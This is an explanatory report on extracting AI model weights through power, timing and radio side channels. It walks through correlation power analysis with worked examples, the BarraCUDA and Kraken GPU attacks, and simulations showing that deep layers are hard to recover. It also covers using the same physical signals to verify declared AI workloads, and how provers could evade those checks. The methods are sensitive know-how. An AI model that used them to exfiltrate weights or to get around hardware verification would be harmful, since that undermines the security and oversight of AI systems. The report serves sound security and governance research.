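# Leakage of AI model weights through hardware side channels, and how to verify what AI hardware is running

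## Weights, side channels and the question of what a machine is running

A side channel is an unintended physical or timing signal that carries information about a computation. The current a chip draws and the time it takes both vary with what it processes, and it also emits weak radio signals. Researchers have exploited side channels since the 1990s, at first to recover secret keys from devices such as smart cards, as Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) recount in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*. Accelerators, the chips built for AI arithmetic, leak in the same way, and the secret they hold may be a model that cost many millions of dollars to train. One question is how much of a model a thief could reconstruct from the electrical and radio traces of the machine running it. Another is whether an inspector could use those traces to tell what a machine is doing without relying on its owner's word.

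### Weights and where they sit

A modern AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a plan for combining them, called the architecture. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model's outputs are good. The architecture specifies how many layers of calculation there are, what type they are, and how they connect.

A thief would want a model's weights. RAND (2024), a policy research organisation, singles them out because they are the product of everything expensive in developing a model, from the data to the computing time. It cites training costs of 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the weights avoids those costs, but still needs the architecture, which they might infer from the structure of the weights, and enough hardware to run the model. In 2024, RAND put the cost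 of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Once they can run the model, no one can restrict or monitor what they do with it.

What the weights do is simple, one step at a time. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of physical attacks on neural networks, give the example of a small network that labels pictures. Each unit in its first layer takes the inputs, multiplies each by a weight of its own, adds up the products and adds one more learned number, the bias:

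$$c = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + x_3 w_3 + b$$

The result goes through a simple non-linear function and becomes an input to the next layer. A large language model does much the same with thousands of inputs to each sum. Multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products accounts for most of the arithmetic and most of the running time, according to Qaiss and colleagues, who write the sum as a running total:

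$$z_{i+1} = w_i x_i + z_i, \qquad z_0 = 0$$

Suppose the inputs are 2, 1 and 3 and the weights are 4, −1 and 2. The running total of their products is 8, then 7, then 13. These partial sums matter because each one combines secret weights with inputs an attacker may already know.

While a model runs, copies of its weights sit in several places at once. The main one is high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack and seal into the same package as the accelerator, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST. A language model often has to load its weights from this memory for every token it produces. The weights pass through caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip, and end up in registers, the tiny stores beside the arithmetic circuits that hold the numbers in use. On Nvidia's GPUs, specialised matrix units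 called Tensor Cores do most of the multiplying, and each of their instructions overwrites registers with a result that depends on the weights. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, aim their measurements at those registers.

Model weights are much larger than the secrets that side-channel attacks have traditionally targeted. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 gigabytes, or 560 billion bits, at 8 bits per weight, and twice that at 16 bits. According to RAND, frontier models are terabytes in size. An AES encryption key, a classic side-channel target, can be as short as 128 bits, so the 8-bit version of the 70-billion-weight model is as long as about four billion such keys. An attacker who recovers one weight has demonstrated a leak but is still missing almost all of the model.

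### Why a working circuit gives itself away

A chip represents each bit as a voltage on a very small wire, and the wire, with the transistors attached to it, behaves like a tiny rechargeable store of electricity. Switching a bit from 0 to 1 fills the store from the power supply. Switching it back drains it. A wire that keeps its value draws almost nothing. The textbook formula for the power that this switching consumes is

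$$P = \alpha C V^2 f$$

where *C* is the total capacitance of the wires, *V* the supply voltage, *f* the clock frequency and α the share of the capacitance that charges in a clock cycle. The first three have nothing to do with the data. The data come in through α.

In the example above, when the running total goes from 8 to 7, a four-bit register changes from 1000 to 0111, and all four bits flip. If the second weight were 1 instead of −1, the total would go from 8 to 9 (1000 to 1001), and only one bit would flip. Changing the weight therefore slightly changes the current the chip draws. A leakage model is a formula that predicts the signal from the data in this way. The most common ones count either the bits that flip (the Hamming distance) or the bits that are 1 (the Hamming weight). Correlation power analysis, covered in the next section, looks for the weight whose predicted signal best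 matches a set of recordings, called traces.

The effect is far harder to see on a real accelerator than on paper. A GPU runs its calculations in groups of 32 threads, with many groups running at once. The current in the supply cable is the sum of what they all draw, so the bit flips in one register barely change it. Averaging over many traces can reduce this measurement difficulty.

The same currents also produce the radio signal. A changing current makes a changing magnetic field, and accelerating charges emit electromagnetic waves. Close to the source, in the near field, a small probe can pick up the activity of one region of the chip. In the far field, the emission travels as an ordinary radio wave, and an antenna receives signals from different regions mixed together. Horvath and colleagues give the usual formula for the boundary, R = 2D²/λ, where *D* is the largest dimension of the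 source and λ is the wavelength. At one gigahertz, the far field of a source 30 centimetres across, roughly the length of a graphics card, begins about 60 centimetres away.

An attacker needs only a clock to measure timing. A deeper network takes longer to run, and some chips skip multiplications by zero, so an attacker can infer something about the network, and sometimes about its inputs, from the duration of a run. Other side channels are more logical than physical, such as the pattern in which a program reads memory.

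### How this differs from other ways of losing a model

The obvious way to steal a model is to break into a computer and copy the file, which yields every weight exactly. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Ordinary computer security tools, such as encryption, access controls and alarms on large outgoing transfers, are meant to prevent copying. A side-channel attacker bypasses these tools, because the weights must be in usable form when the hardware multiplies them, but gets only noisy estimates of the weights.

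Others have tried to reconstruct a model using only its answers to questions sent through its public interface. Horvath and colleagues point out that the provider can limit the questions or make the answers less precise. Some mathematical attacks solve for the weights from outputs, but Qaiss and colleagues note that these have needed small, simple networks and high-precision arithmetic, typically 64 bits per number, where commercial systems use 16 or fewer. Someone monitoring the hardware has an advantage because the traces depend on intermediate results that the interface never shows.

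A covert channel resembles a side channel, except that someone sends the information deliberately. Malicious software might vary a chip's workload so that its power draw encodes a message, or a hidden part in a server might transmit by radio. The sender can choose a stronger, cleaner pattern than accidental leakage would provide. Even so, the model's size gives it some protection. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) calculates that sending the 560 billion bits above at 5 kilobits per second would take more than three years.

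### What an attacker can reach

Much depends on how close the attacker can get to the hardware. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes AI data centers as likely tempting targets for adversaries such as China and Russia, and a state may have options that a rival company or a curious customer lacks.

The least privileged attacker is another customer on the same server. Attacks from this position run entirely in software, so Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, class them as remote. Cloud companies can divide one Nvidia GPU into partitions for different tenants, which the hardware is supposed to isolate from one another. *PAGE404* (2026) shows that on Nvidia's Grace Hopper machines the partitions still share a counter of memory accesses, and that a spy in one partition can use it to recognise which of ten GPU programs is running in another,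 with 94% accuracy. In a test reported in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), a tenant confined to one small partition of an A100 could read the power draw of the whole device through Nvidia's ordinary monitoring software. The readings in that paper's main measurements were 20 milliseconds apart. A GPU goes through millions of clock cycles in that time, so such readings can reveal what kind of work it is doing but are poorly suited to finding individual weights.

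An attacker in the same room, or the next one, can use an antenna. At a security conference in 2026, Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented ModelSpy, which recovers a network's complete architecture from several metres away, even through walls. Horvath and colleagues detected leakage from a GPU running a language model from 100 centimetres away, through glass. However, the architecture contains much less information than the weights, and detecting a signal is much easier than recovering parameters from it.

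An attacker with physical access to the device can put a probe at the chip or on its power supply. Most recovery of weights through power and radio signals has relied on such access. This is a concern for cameras, drones and other products that leave the maker's control. The *SoK* survey gives the hypothetical example of a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine. In a data center, the attacker would be a technician, an intruder or the operator itself.

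Finally, an attacker who controls part of the supply chain can alter the hardware before it arrives. A sensor placed inside the server can take near-field measurements permanently, and a transmitter next to it turns the side channel into a covert channel. MIRI's post accounts for states hiding devices where they would not expect even a trained inspector to find them.

An attacker needs more than access. The attacks on weights that Horváth and colleagues reviewed all assume that the attacker knows the inputs and either knows the architecture or extracts it first. The survey's general threat model also assumes that the attacker has an identical device to practise on. These conditions are easy to meet for a camera on a workbench but much harder to meet for a server rack in a guarded building.

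### Provers and verifiers

The oversight question comes from arms control. Suppose two governments that don't trust each other agree that nobody will train or widely deploy a powerful model before it has passed certain safety tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this situation using two roles from computer security. The prover operates the hardware and makes claims about it, and the verifier checks those claims. A prover may be a company or a government, and a verifier may be a government body or an outside organisation, as the International Atomic Energy Agency is for nuclear material.

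The prover first declares which large clusters it owns and what it uses them for, and backs this with the weights, data and code involved, in a form that keeps them confidential. The remaining checks are whether the declared workloads are described truthfully and whether anything undeclared is running. A prover fails the first check if it declares one model and serves another. It can pass that check and still break the agreement by training a second, undeclared model in the spare capacity. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests for this kind of hidden training.

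Baker and colleagues raise two more problems, which are how to tell whether an honestly declared workload meets the rules and whether the prover has secret data centers elsewhere. Signals from a known machine help little with either. Their framework is meant for large projects, on the order of thousands of high-end chips running for months, because smaller ones could fall within a sensor's margin of error. Since a rational cheater would target the weakest check, all of the checks have to hold.

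Stealing information from AI hardware and verifying what it is running rely on the same physical signals, and some of the same researchers work on both. Gabriel Kulp, a co-author of the Baker framework, directs Intelligence Security Laboratories, a nonprofit that works on securing AI data centers. Kulp's current project for MATS, a research fellowship programme, studies information that enters or leaves hardware in surprising ways, "to steal information, monitor for compliance, or establish covert communication channels". Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, showed a route to theft by reconstructing text from a record of which parts of a model had handled each token. For compliance monitoring, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around a GPU's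 supply cable and used the readings to tell training from ordinary use. An earlier MATS project of Kulp's offered fellows a data center GPU with sensors on its power supply and near the chip, to look for leaks of prompts, responses or weights, and also to train a model to leak on purpose. An inspector's probe needs the same physical access as a thief's, so shielding against theft can also block inspection.

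Published results differ on how much of a model an attacker can recover. Horvath and colleagues extracted weights from a small network on Tensor Cores and argue that an attacker often needs only a fraction of a large model's weights, such as the few that a company changed when it adapted a public model. Qaiss and colleagues gave a simulated attacker perfect, noise-free measurements and still found it nearly impossible to recover a whole trained network exactly, though approximate copies were easier to obtain. The two teams overlap, with Horvath, Lejla Batina and Yuval Yarom on both papers.

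Proposals for verifying what AI hardware is running differ in what the verifier must trust. One approach relies on security features that let the chip report on its own work. It promises the fullest view of what the chip does, provided the prover cannot tamper with those features. Gargiulo and Kulp prefer a sensor that belongs to the verifier, because an operator can forge or replay readings from ordinary on-chip monitoring. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would take a cryptographic fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that an auditor can later demand the original data and check it. Baker and colleagues would layer such methods, but they expect a determined prover to find ways around the technical ones until the engineering is much more advanced.

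## The case that side channels can reveal weights

The signal from a single weight is faint, but a deployed model uses the same weights on every run, so an attacker can record the signal thousands or millions of times and average away much of the noise. The attacker can also work on one weight at a time, so the effort grows roughly in proportion to the size of the model. Since 2018 researchers have demonstrated working attacks, first on microcontrollers, then on small Nvidia GPUs and, in 2026, on Tensor Cores.

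### How the attack finds a weight

Qaiss and colleagues describe how correlation power analysis works on a neural network. The attacker runs the model on many known inputs and records a trace each time. The attacker then lists the possible values of a secret weight. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values. A 16-bit weight has 65,536, but attackers usually search only between about −5 and 5, where most trained weights lie.

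For each candidate, the attacker works out what the chip would have calculated if that candidate were the true weight. This takes one step of the running total, $z_{i+1} = w_i x_i + z_i$. The attacker knows the input $x_i$. They also know the old total $z_i$, because they have already recovered the weights that went into it. Each candidate for $w_i$ therefore gives a definite new total for every trace, and a leakage model turns that total into a predicted signal. In terms of the running total, the Hamming-weight and Hamming-distance models are

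$$L_{\text{weight}} = \mathrm{HW}(z_{i+1}), \qquad L_{\text{distance}} = \mathrm{HW}(z_i \oplus z_{i+1})$$

where HW counts the bits that are 1 and ⊕ marks the bits in which two numbers differ.

The hardware determines which leakage model fits better. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) explains that a microcontroller resets the wires of its data bus to zero before every instruction, so the power it takes to load a number depends on how many of the number's bits are ones. A GPU register normally still holds the old total when the new one arrives, so it is natural to count the bits that flip instead.

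Every candidate now comes with a list of predictions, one per trace. The attacker compares the list with the measurements using Pearson's correlation coefficient:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k (h_k - \bar h)(t_k - \bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (h_k - \bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (t_k - \bar t)^2}}$$

Here $h_k$ is the prediction for trace *k*, $t_k$ is the signal measured when the chip handles the weight, and the bars denote averages. A value of 1 means the prediction and measurement rise and fall together exactly, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. The coefficient doesn't depend on scale or offset, so the attacker doesn't need to know how much current one extra bit draws. The attacker chooses the candidate with the highest correlation.

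### A worked example

Suppose the secret weight is 3, the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the chip leaks the number of ones in each product without any noise. The products are 3, 6, 9 and 15, or 11, 110, 1001 and 1111 in binary, so the four readings are 2, 2, 2 and 4. The attacker tries the candidates from 1 to 7. The two right-hand columns of the table repeat the attack for a register that already holds a running total of 1 before each product is added. The readings for the secret weight are then 1, 3, 2 and 1.

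| Candidate | Ones in the product | Correlation | Ones in the total, starting from 1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.58 | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.58 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 1 | 1, 3, 2, 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.58 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 0.17 | 2, 3, 1, 3 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 1 | 3, 3, 3, 5 | −0.52 |
| 7 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | undefined | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.94 |

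With products alone, the attacker can rule out 5 but can't choose between 3 and 6. Doubling a binary number adds a zero at the end and leaves the number of ones unchanged, so more traces of the same kind would never separate 3 from 6. Adding the known running total of 1 before counting the ones does separate them, because the two counts no longer always match, and candidate 6 drops to −0.52.

Candidate 7 scores 0.94 in the right-hand column by coincidence, which can happen with only four traces. A fifth trace with an input of 9 would lower its score to 0.38, while the true weight would stay at 1. On real hardware, noise also lowers the true weight's score, and the attacker may need thousands or millions of traces before the true weight stands out.

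Horváth and colleagues describe the tie as a general difficulty, because sums of products are linear and several candidates can lead to the same prediction. Counting flips in the running total often works better than counting ones. The first weight is still difficult, because the total before it is zero and the number of flips therefore equals the number of ones in the product. Horváth and colleagues suggest guessing the first two weights together.

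Once the attacker chooses a value for a weight, they add its contribution to the running total and move on to the next weight. After the last weight in a layer, they can calculate the layer's outputs, which are the inputs to the next layer. A layer with 288 weights of 8 bits each takes 288 × 256 = 73,728 comparisons this way, whereas guessing all the weights at once would mean searching through 256^288 combinations. But each step relies on the earlier ones being right, and Qaiss and colleagues found that the method fails in deep layers.

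### Microcontrollers

Batina and colleagues tried the attack on an 8-bit and a 32-bit microcontroller, small processors of the kind used in wearables and household devices. They measured radio emissions close to the chip while it ran networks with up to three hidden layers.

A microcontroller performs one operation after another, so its traces are unusually easy to read. Each unit of the network appeared as a burst of multiplications followed by the unit's non-linear function, and the researchers could count the units by eye. They identified each function by its running time. On the 8-bit chip, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, took 6 microseconds on average, and the more complicated sigmoid function took 189. To find the boundaries between layers, they attacked a unit twice, under different assumptions about which layer its inputs came from, and kept the assumption that gave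 the higher correlation.

Batina and colleagues searched for the weights in steps of 0.01, using about 1,000 traces. In one case, the attack's top candidate was 0.890625 when the true weight was 0.89. They count this as a success because the attacker still learns most of what they want to know from a weight that is off in the fourth decimal place, whereas one wrong bit makes a cryptographic key useless. They argue that this can make weights an easier target than keys. The 32-bit chip gave a noisier signal and needed about twice as many measurements.

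By 2019 the team had moved on to larger networks on the 32-bit chip. One read handwritten digits and had four hidden layers of 200 units each. The original classified 98.16% of test images correctly, and the reconstructed copy 98.15%. Another was an image classifier with three convolutional layers, in which small grids of weights, called kernels, slide across the picture and detect local patterns such as edges. The original's accuracy was 78.47% and the copy's was 78.11%, and the attack used around 50,000 traces.

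These copies are strong evidence that side channels can reveal weights, because they show that the recovered weights work together as a network. Most later experiments recovered isolated weights or layers and never assembled a working model from them. But the target was a microcontroller that runs at up to 84 megahertz and does its multiplications in sequence, which makes it about the easiest kind of target for an attacker. Qaiss and colleagues say that earlier attacks generally dealt with toy examples or, at most, the first two layers of larger networks.

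Other groups attacked neural networks running on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure. Some of these networks had binary weights, which can take only two values, and the best attack recovered them with 100% accuracy, according to the survey by Horváth and colleagues. Weights with more bits were harder to recover. Horváth and colleagues also note that most papers on weight recovery demonstrated their method on a single 3×3 kernel, which has nine weights.

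In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) used this method to recover all 32 bits of one weight from a microcontroller. They learned from the hardware how the signal depends on the data, rather than assuming a formula. They loaded the board with random weights of their own, recorded 50,000 traces, grouped them by the number of 1 bits in the first product and averaged each group. They then loaded a network with a fixed secret weight of 1.43 and checked which candidate weight best explained the new traces.

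The noise was two to three times larger than the difference between neighbouring counts, so a single trace carried little information. With 171 traces, the attack found the exact weight in 99 of 100 attempts, and with 263 or more it never failed. The wrong candidates that took the most traces to rule out included the true weight divided by 2, by 4 and by 16, a practical case of the tie between 3 and 6. Halving a floating-point number changes its exponent but not its digits, so the tie isn't exact and more traces resolve it.

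The experiment covered one of the network's 67 weights, in the first layer. Fillo and colleagues also learned the signal on the same board they later attacked, so small differences between copies of the chip did not affect the attack. A thief would usually have to learn the signal on a different board.

### BarraCUDA and the first weights from a GPU

A GPU is a much harder target because it runs many threads at once, and the time at which it executes a particular thread varies from run to run. Before 2023, physical attacks on GPUs had recovered the architecture of networks but none of their weights. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recovered weights from two Nvidia Jetson boards, which are small computers with a built-in GPU, used in products such as robots.

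The attack has two phases. The attacker first practises on an identical board with weights they have chosen. They study the compiled program to learn the order in which the GPU adds up the products, because they must know which products are already in the running total. They also look for the moments in the trace when each weight affects the signal. In the second phase, they record the target and carry out the correlation attack at those moments.

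On the older board, the Jetson Nano, Horvath and colleagues targeted EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of weights stored as 16-bit numbers. They report extracting 9,564 parameters from its first two layers, using up to 20 million traces. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, with 8-bit weights, they extracted 316 parameters from the first layer, using 300,000 traces on average and at most 3 million. Both networks had random weights, so the experiment did not test whether trained weights behave differently.

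Recording took ten days on the older board and one day on the newer one. The analysis then took five or six minutes per weight. At six minutes each, 9,564 parameters would take one machine 40 days. A million weights would take it more than eleven years, but the work divides easily, and a thousand machines would finish in a little over four days. Horvath and colleagues conclude that extracting a full model was beyond their own computing resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state. The estimate rests on the assumption that deeper layers are no harder to attack than early ones, which Qaiss and colleagues later found to be false.

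The 8-bit weights can be harder to recover because the GPU instruction on the newer board multiplies four pairs of numbers at once and adds all four products to the running total. An attacker who sees only the new total has to guess four weights together, from about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. Every later attack on fast hardware faces the same problem. It did not arise in the first layer of this network, where only one of the four slots was in use. For a separate test on a fully connected layer, the researchers supplied inputs in which three of every four numbers were zero, so that only one weight at a time affected the result.

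An attacker can't set the inputs to deeper layers directly. Horvath and colleagues suggest two ways around this. The attacker could record many more runs and keep those in which the right inputs happen to be zero, which ReLU makes fairly common. Or the attacker could solve equations to find first-layer inputs that produce zeros in deeper layers. Horvath and colleagues leave open whether the second method would work in practice.

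To test whether a busier GPU would hide the signal, the researchers had the newer board process 16 images at a time instead of one. This multiplied the number of threads by 14, but 500,000 traces were still enough because the hardware can only execute a limited number of threads at once. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access to their devices.

### Kraken and the Tensor Cores

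*BarraCUDA* attacked a GPU's general-purpose cores. The Tensor Cores do more in parallel, which makes any single thread's signal harder to find. *Kraken*, by several of the same researchers, addressed this by changing what the attacker predicts.

The 32 threads of a group, called a warp, write their results at nearly the same moment. The earlier attack predicted the bit flips of one thread and treated everything else as noise. But in a matrix multiplication the neighbouring threads are doing closely related work. With the Tensor Core instruction in this experiment, the GPU multiplies each weight by 16 different inputs at once, and the attacker knows all 16. For every candidate weight, the attacker can therefore predict all 16 results and add up the flips:

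$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{16} \mathrm{HD}(s_i, s_i')$$

Here $s_i$ is the running total for input *i* before the instruction, $s_i'$ is the total after it, and HD is the Hamming distance between them.

If the 16 counts vary independently and by the same amount, their sum correlates with the measured signal √16 = 4 times as strongly as one count does, whatever the level of other noise. The number of traces needed to detect a weak correlation is inversely proportional to the square of that correlation, so the attacker would need about a sixteenth as many. This estimate is rough because real inputs are not fully independent (neighbouring patches of a picture overlap), but it explains why modelling the group works better than modelling one thread.

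The second improvement works because a network applies the same weight many times. A convolutional layer slides each kernel across the whole image, and a language model multiplies the same weight by a number from every token in the prompt. One trace therefore contains several moments at which the same weight leaks. To reduce the number of recordings needed, Horvath and colleagues combined the signal from two or three of these moments into one value and correlated it with the combined predictions. This should work on any hardware. Cryptographers use a similar technique, called a higher-order attack, to defeat countermeasures.

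The near-field target was again a Jetson Orin Nano, this time running a two-layer image network with 8-bit weights. The researchers recovered all 288 weights of the first layer. The paper gives two different averages for the number of traces, 300,000 and 100,000. In an example that combined three moments, the correct weight ranked first after about 10,000 traces.

The paper contrasts these figures with the millions of traces that BarraCUDA required. This comparison slightly overstates the new method's advantage, because BarraCUDA averaged 300,000 traces for 8-bit weights on the same type of board. But the Tensor Cores are a noisier target, and the GPU in the newer experiment ran at a clock speed almost 50% higher. The clearest gain comes from combining several moments.

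The attackers still had to choose the inputs. Each result depended on four weights, so they set three of the four inputs to zero to guess one weight at a time. Otherwise, they would have had to guess 32 bits together and would probably have needed more traces. They also mention a compromise in which the attacker sets two inputs to zero and recovers the weights in pairs.

### A metre away, through glass

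The same paper contains an exploratory test on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, running Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta language model with about a billion weights. The antenna stood 100 centimetres from the GPU, with a pane of glass in between. Horvath and colleagues first used a leakage test, of the kind evaluators apply to security chips, to establish that changing a single weight in the first layer measurably changed the radio signal. They then tried to recover the values of particular weights.

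They attacked the eighth weight in each of three first-layer matrices, which produce the queries, keys and values that the model uses to relate tokens to one another. They assumed that the attacker already knew the first seven weights. Because this model's first-layer weights fall within a limited range, there were 5,106 candidates. They used 4,000 different inputs and recorded each one 500 times to average out noise, for a total of 2 million traces.

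The paper reports each result as a key rank, the number of wrong candidates that score higher than the right one. The ranks were 0, 4 and 11, so the attack identified one weight and placed the other two among the top dozen candidates. Random guessing would have given an average rank of about 2,550, so the signal clearly contains some information about the weights. At 25 centimetres and without glass, 1 million traces gave better results than 2 million did at the longer distance.

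Whether 100 centimetres counts as far field depends on which parts of the card are radiating. Horvath and colleagues apply the usual formula to the GPU die, which is 2.5 centimetres across, and calculate that the far field begins at about one centimetre. They acknowledge that other parts may radiate too. If the whole card did, the far field would begin at roughly a metre and a half. An attacker 100 centimetres away wouldn't have to open the computer, so the distinction affects the physics of the signal more than the threat.

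The assumption about the first seven weights matters much more. One Tensor Core result in this model combines eight products, and guessing eight 16-bit weights at once would mean 2 to the power of 128 combinations. The paper proposes a shortcut for an attacker who can hold the other seven inputs fixed while varying the eighth. The other seven products then add up to a constant of at most 32 bits, and the attacker guesses this constant along with one weight, which comes to about 22 trillion combinations per weight. That takes a lot of computation but is conceivable for someone who wants only a few weights.

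However, users of a language model can't hold individual inputs fixed, because the model converts each token into a preset list of numbers, called an embedding, before the first multiplication. Users can choose the tokens but not the numbers in the list. Horvath and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to target the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores. They could not work out exactly how the hardware adds up the results of these multiplications, and they leave such an attack to future work. They describe exploiting the leakage at a distance as "not yet practical".

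### How much the assumptions matter

All of the GPU attacks assume that the attacker already knows the model's architecture. This is probably the easiest assumption to justify, because many companies build on published designs, and an attacker can often recover an unknown architecture from the same kinds of signals, as ModelSpy did from several metres away.

The requirement that the attacker know the inputs is harder to meet. Someone who owns the device or sends it requests knows what goes into the first layer. But a commercial server usually batches requests from many customers, and the attacker would know only their own. The long-distance leakage tests in *Kraken* avoided this problem by filling each batch with copies of a single input.

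The near-field attacks also required the attacker to open the device. The boards had one streaming multiprocessor, a block of cores that handles part of the chip's work, in the first case and eight in the second. A data center GPU has many more. Horvath and colleagues expect that an attacker would have to locate them all and, for a very large network, use several probes at once. They think this would add cost but is not a fundamental barrier. They are extrapolating from the smaller boards, since none of these experiments tried it.

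Finally, the targets had no protection against side channels, and in 2018 Batina and colleagues knew of no public neural network software that had any. Cryptographers have two well-tested defences, shuffling and masking. Shuffling changes the order of the multiplications from run to run, so the attacker no longer knows when the chip handles a given weight. Masking mixes the data with fresh random numbers, so the signal no longer depends on the weight in a predictable way. Both slow the computation and need a supply of good random numbers.

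*BarraCUDA* also suggests a defense with less overhead, which is to start the running total at the bias instead of at zero. A network normally adds the bias after summing the products. Starting with the bias would force the attacker to guess it and the first weight together. With 16-bit numbers, that raises the number of combinations from 65,536 to about 4.3 billion. The defense would not help with 8-bit weights on the boards in the study, because there the bias is a 32-bit floating-point number and doesn't fit the integer register that holds the total.

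## The case that recovering a whole model is much harder

The attacks described so far recovered at most one or two layers on anything faster than a microcontroller. *BarraCUDA* assumed that deeper layers would need no more traces than the first ones. Qaiss and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken*, tested this assumption in late 2026. They found that the difficulty rises steeply with depth, even for an attacker with perfect measurements.

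### An attacker with perfect measurements

The study simulated its traces instead of measuring them with probes or antennas. A program ran a known network on many images and calculated, for every weight, the exact number that the leakage model predicts, such as how many bits flip in the running total. Each trace was a list of these numbers, with no noise. The simulated attacker knew the images and the architecture, and used correlation power analysis to recover the weights one by one and layer by layer, using its earlier guesses to recover later ones.

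The main target was a trained eight-layer network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes with 84.45% accuracy. It has about 550,000 weights, stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers. The simulation also made the attack easier in two other ways. Each step added a single product to the running total, whereas a Tensor Core may combine eight or more, and the attacker did not have to recover the parameters of the normalisation layers, which rescale the data between the other layers.

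Under the same ideal conditions, an attacker needs fewer than ten traces to recover a full AES key, but the simulated attacker still got some of the small network's weights wrong with 150,000 traces. Without noise, such errors can only happen if a wrong candidate predicts the same signal as the true weight in every trace. Neural networks produce these ties for two reasons.

### Rounding hides the difference between neighbouring weights

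A floating-point number works like scientific notation. It has a sign, an exponent and a significand, which holds the digits. The significand has a fixed length, so the gaps between the numbers a chip can store get wider as the numbers get larger.

A toy format with three binary digits after the leading 1 can store numbers in steps of 0.125 between 1 and 2, steps of 0.5 between 4 and 8, and steps of 4 between 32 and 64. Suppose the true weight is 1.375, the next candidate up is 1.5, and the input is 1. The chip adds the product of the weight and the input to the running total, then rounds the result to the nearest number the format can store.

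| Running total before | New total if the weight is 1.375 | New total if the weight is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.875 | 2 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 32 | 32 | 32 |

When the total starts at 0.5, the two candidates give different results. When it starts at 4, the exact sums are 5.375 and 5.5, but the chip stores both as 5.5. When it starts at 32, the product is too small to change the total, so this step contains no information about the weight.

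Rounding can make different weights give identical results even in the 16-bit format, which has ten digits after the leading 1. Qaiss and colleagues compared each true weight with its nearest neighbours and found that rounding in the multiplication alone made the results identical for about 25% of inputs. The figure was about 50% for the second weight in a sum and approached 100% towards the end of long sums, because the running total tends to grow as the chip adds more products.

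In a neural network, a nearly correct guess at a weight predicts nearly the same signal as the correct weight, so the two are hard to tell apart. Guesses at an AES key are easier to distinguish because the step that attackers target is designed so that changing one bit of the key scrambles the output, which also changes the predicted signal greatly.

Rounding matters least at the start of a sum. The microcontroller attack by Fillo and colleagues targeted the first weight of the first layer, and the true weight outscored all of its 1,024 nearest neighbours after only seven traces. That network also used 32-bit numbers, which have 23 binary digits after the leading 1. The low trace counts are therefore weak evidence of how many traces an attacker would need to recover a weight several hundred products into a 16-bit sum.

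### Deep layers see less variety

Correlation also needs inputs that differ from one trace to the next. An image classifier gradually discards differences between images, since thousands of different cat photographs should all get the same label. Different images therefore produce similar or identical intermediate values more often in deeper layers. ReLU adds to the problem by producing many zeros. If a weight's input is zero in every trace, all candidate values for that weight predict the same signal.

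The choice of images therefore matters. With 10,000 traces, real photographs gave far fewer errors in the deeper layers than the random-pixel images often used in earlier attacks. From the fifth layer onward, photographs that the network usually misclassified gave worse results than other photographs.

Qaiss and colleagues partly solved the problem for VGG-11, a larger image classifier. A convolutional layer applies the same weight at many positions in the image, and some positions have more varied inputs than others. With one fixed position, 40,000 traces were not enough, but the attack produced a copy as accurate as the original when the attacker chose the position with the most distinct inputs for each weight. The attack could not recover some weights in a later layer because their inputs were always zero, but those weights had no effect on the network's answers.

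The signs of the weights can also be ambiguous. If all the inputs to a kernel are zero or positive, as they are straight after ReLU, reversing the sign of every weight in the kernel barely changes the predicted signal, and the correlation between the two predictions stayed above 0.998. Some copies of the small network consistently failed on one class for this reason, but the attacker could fix them with a few labelled images.

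### Why random test models mislead

The networks in *BarraCUDA* had random weights. To see whether this matters, Qaiss and colleagues filled their eight-layer architecture with random weights in two ways and attacked each version with 10,000 noise-free traces.

First they drew the weights evenly from between −5 and 5, as the *BarraCUDA* team had done. The outputs grew from layer to layer until they exceeded the largest number the 16-bit format can hold. They then tried the much smaller random weights that the programming library PyTorch uses to start training, and the outputs shrank towards zero. In both networks, the outputs came to vary too little for correlation to work, and every weight recovered from the fourth or fifth layer onward was wrong. The same attack worked in much deeper layers of the trained network.

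A random network is therefore a poor substitute for a trained one, and its deep layers are harder to recover than a trained network's. An experiment that stops after two layers doesn't reach the deep layers, so its success is weak evidence about the rest of a trained model.

### How the number of traces grows

The table gives the main results of the simulations. A usable copy is one that matches the original's accuracy on test images.

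| Target | Layers | Weights | Goal | Noise-free traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
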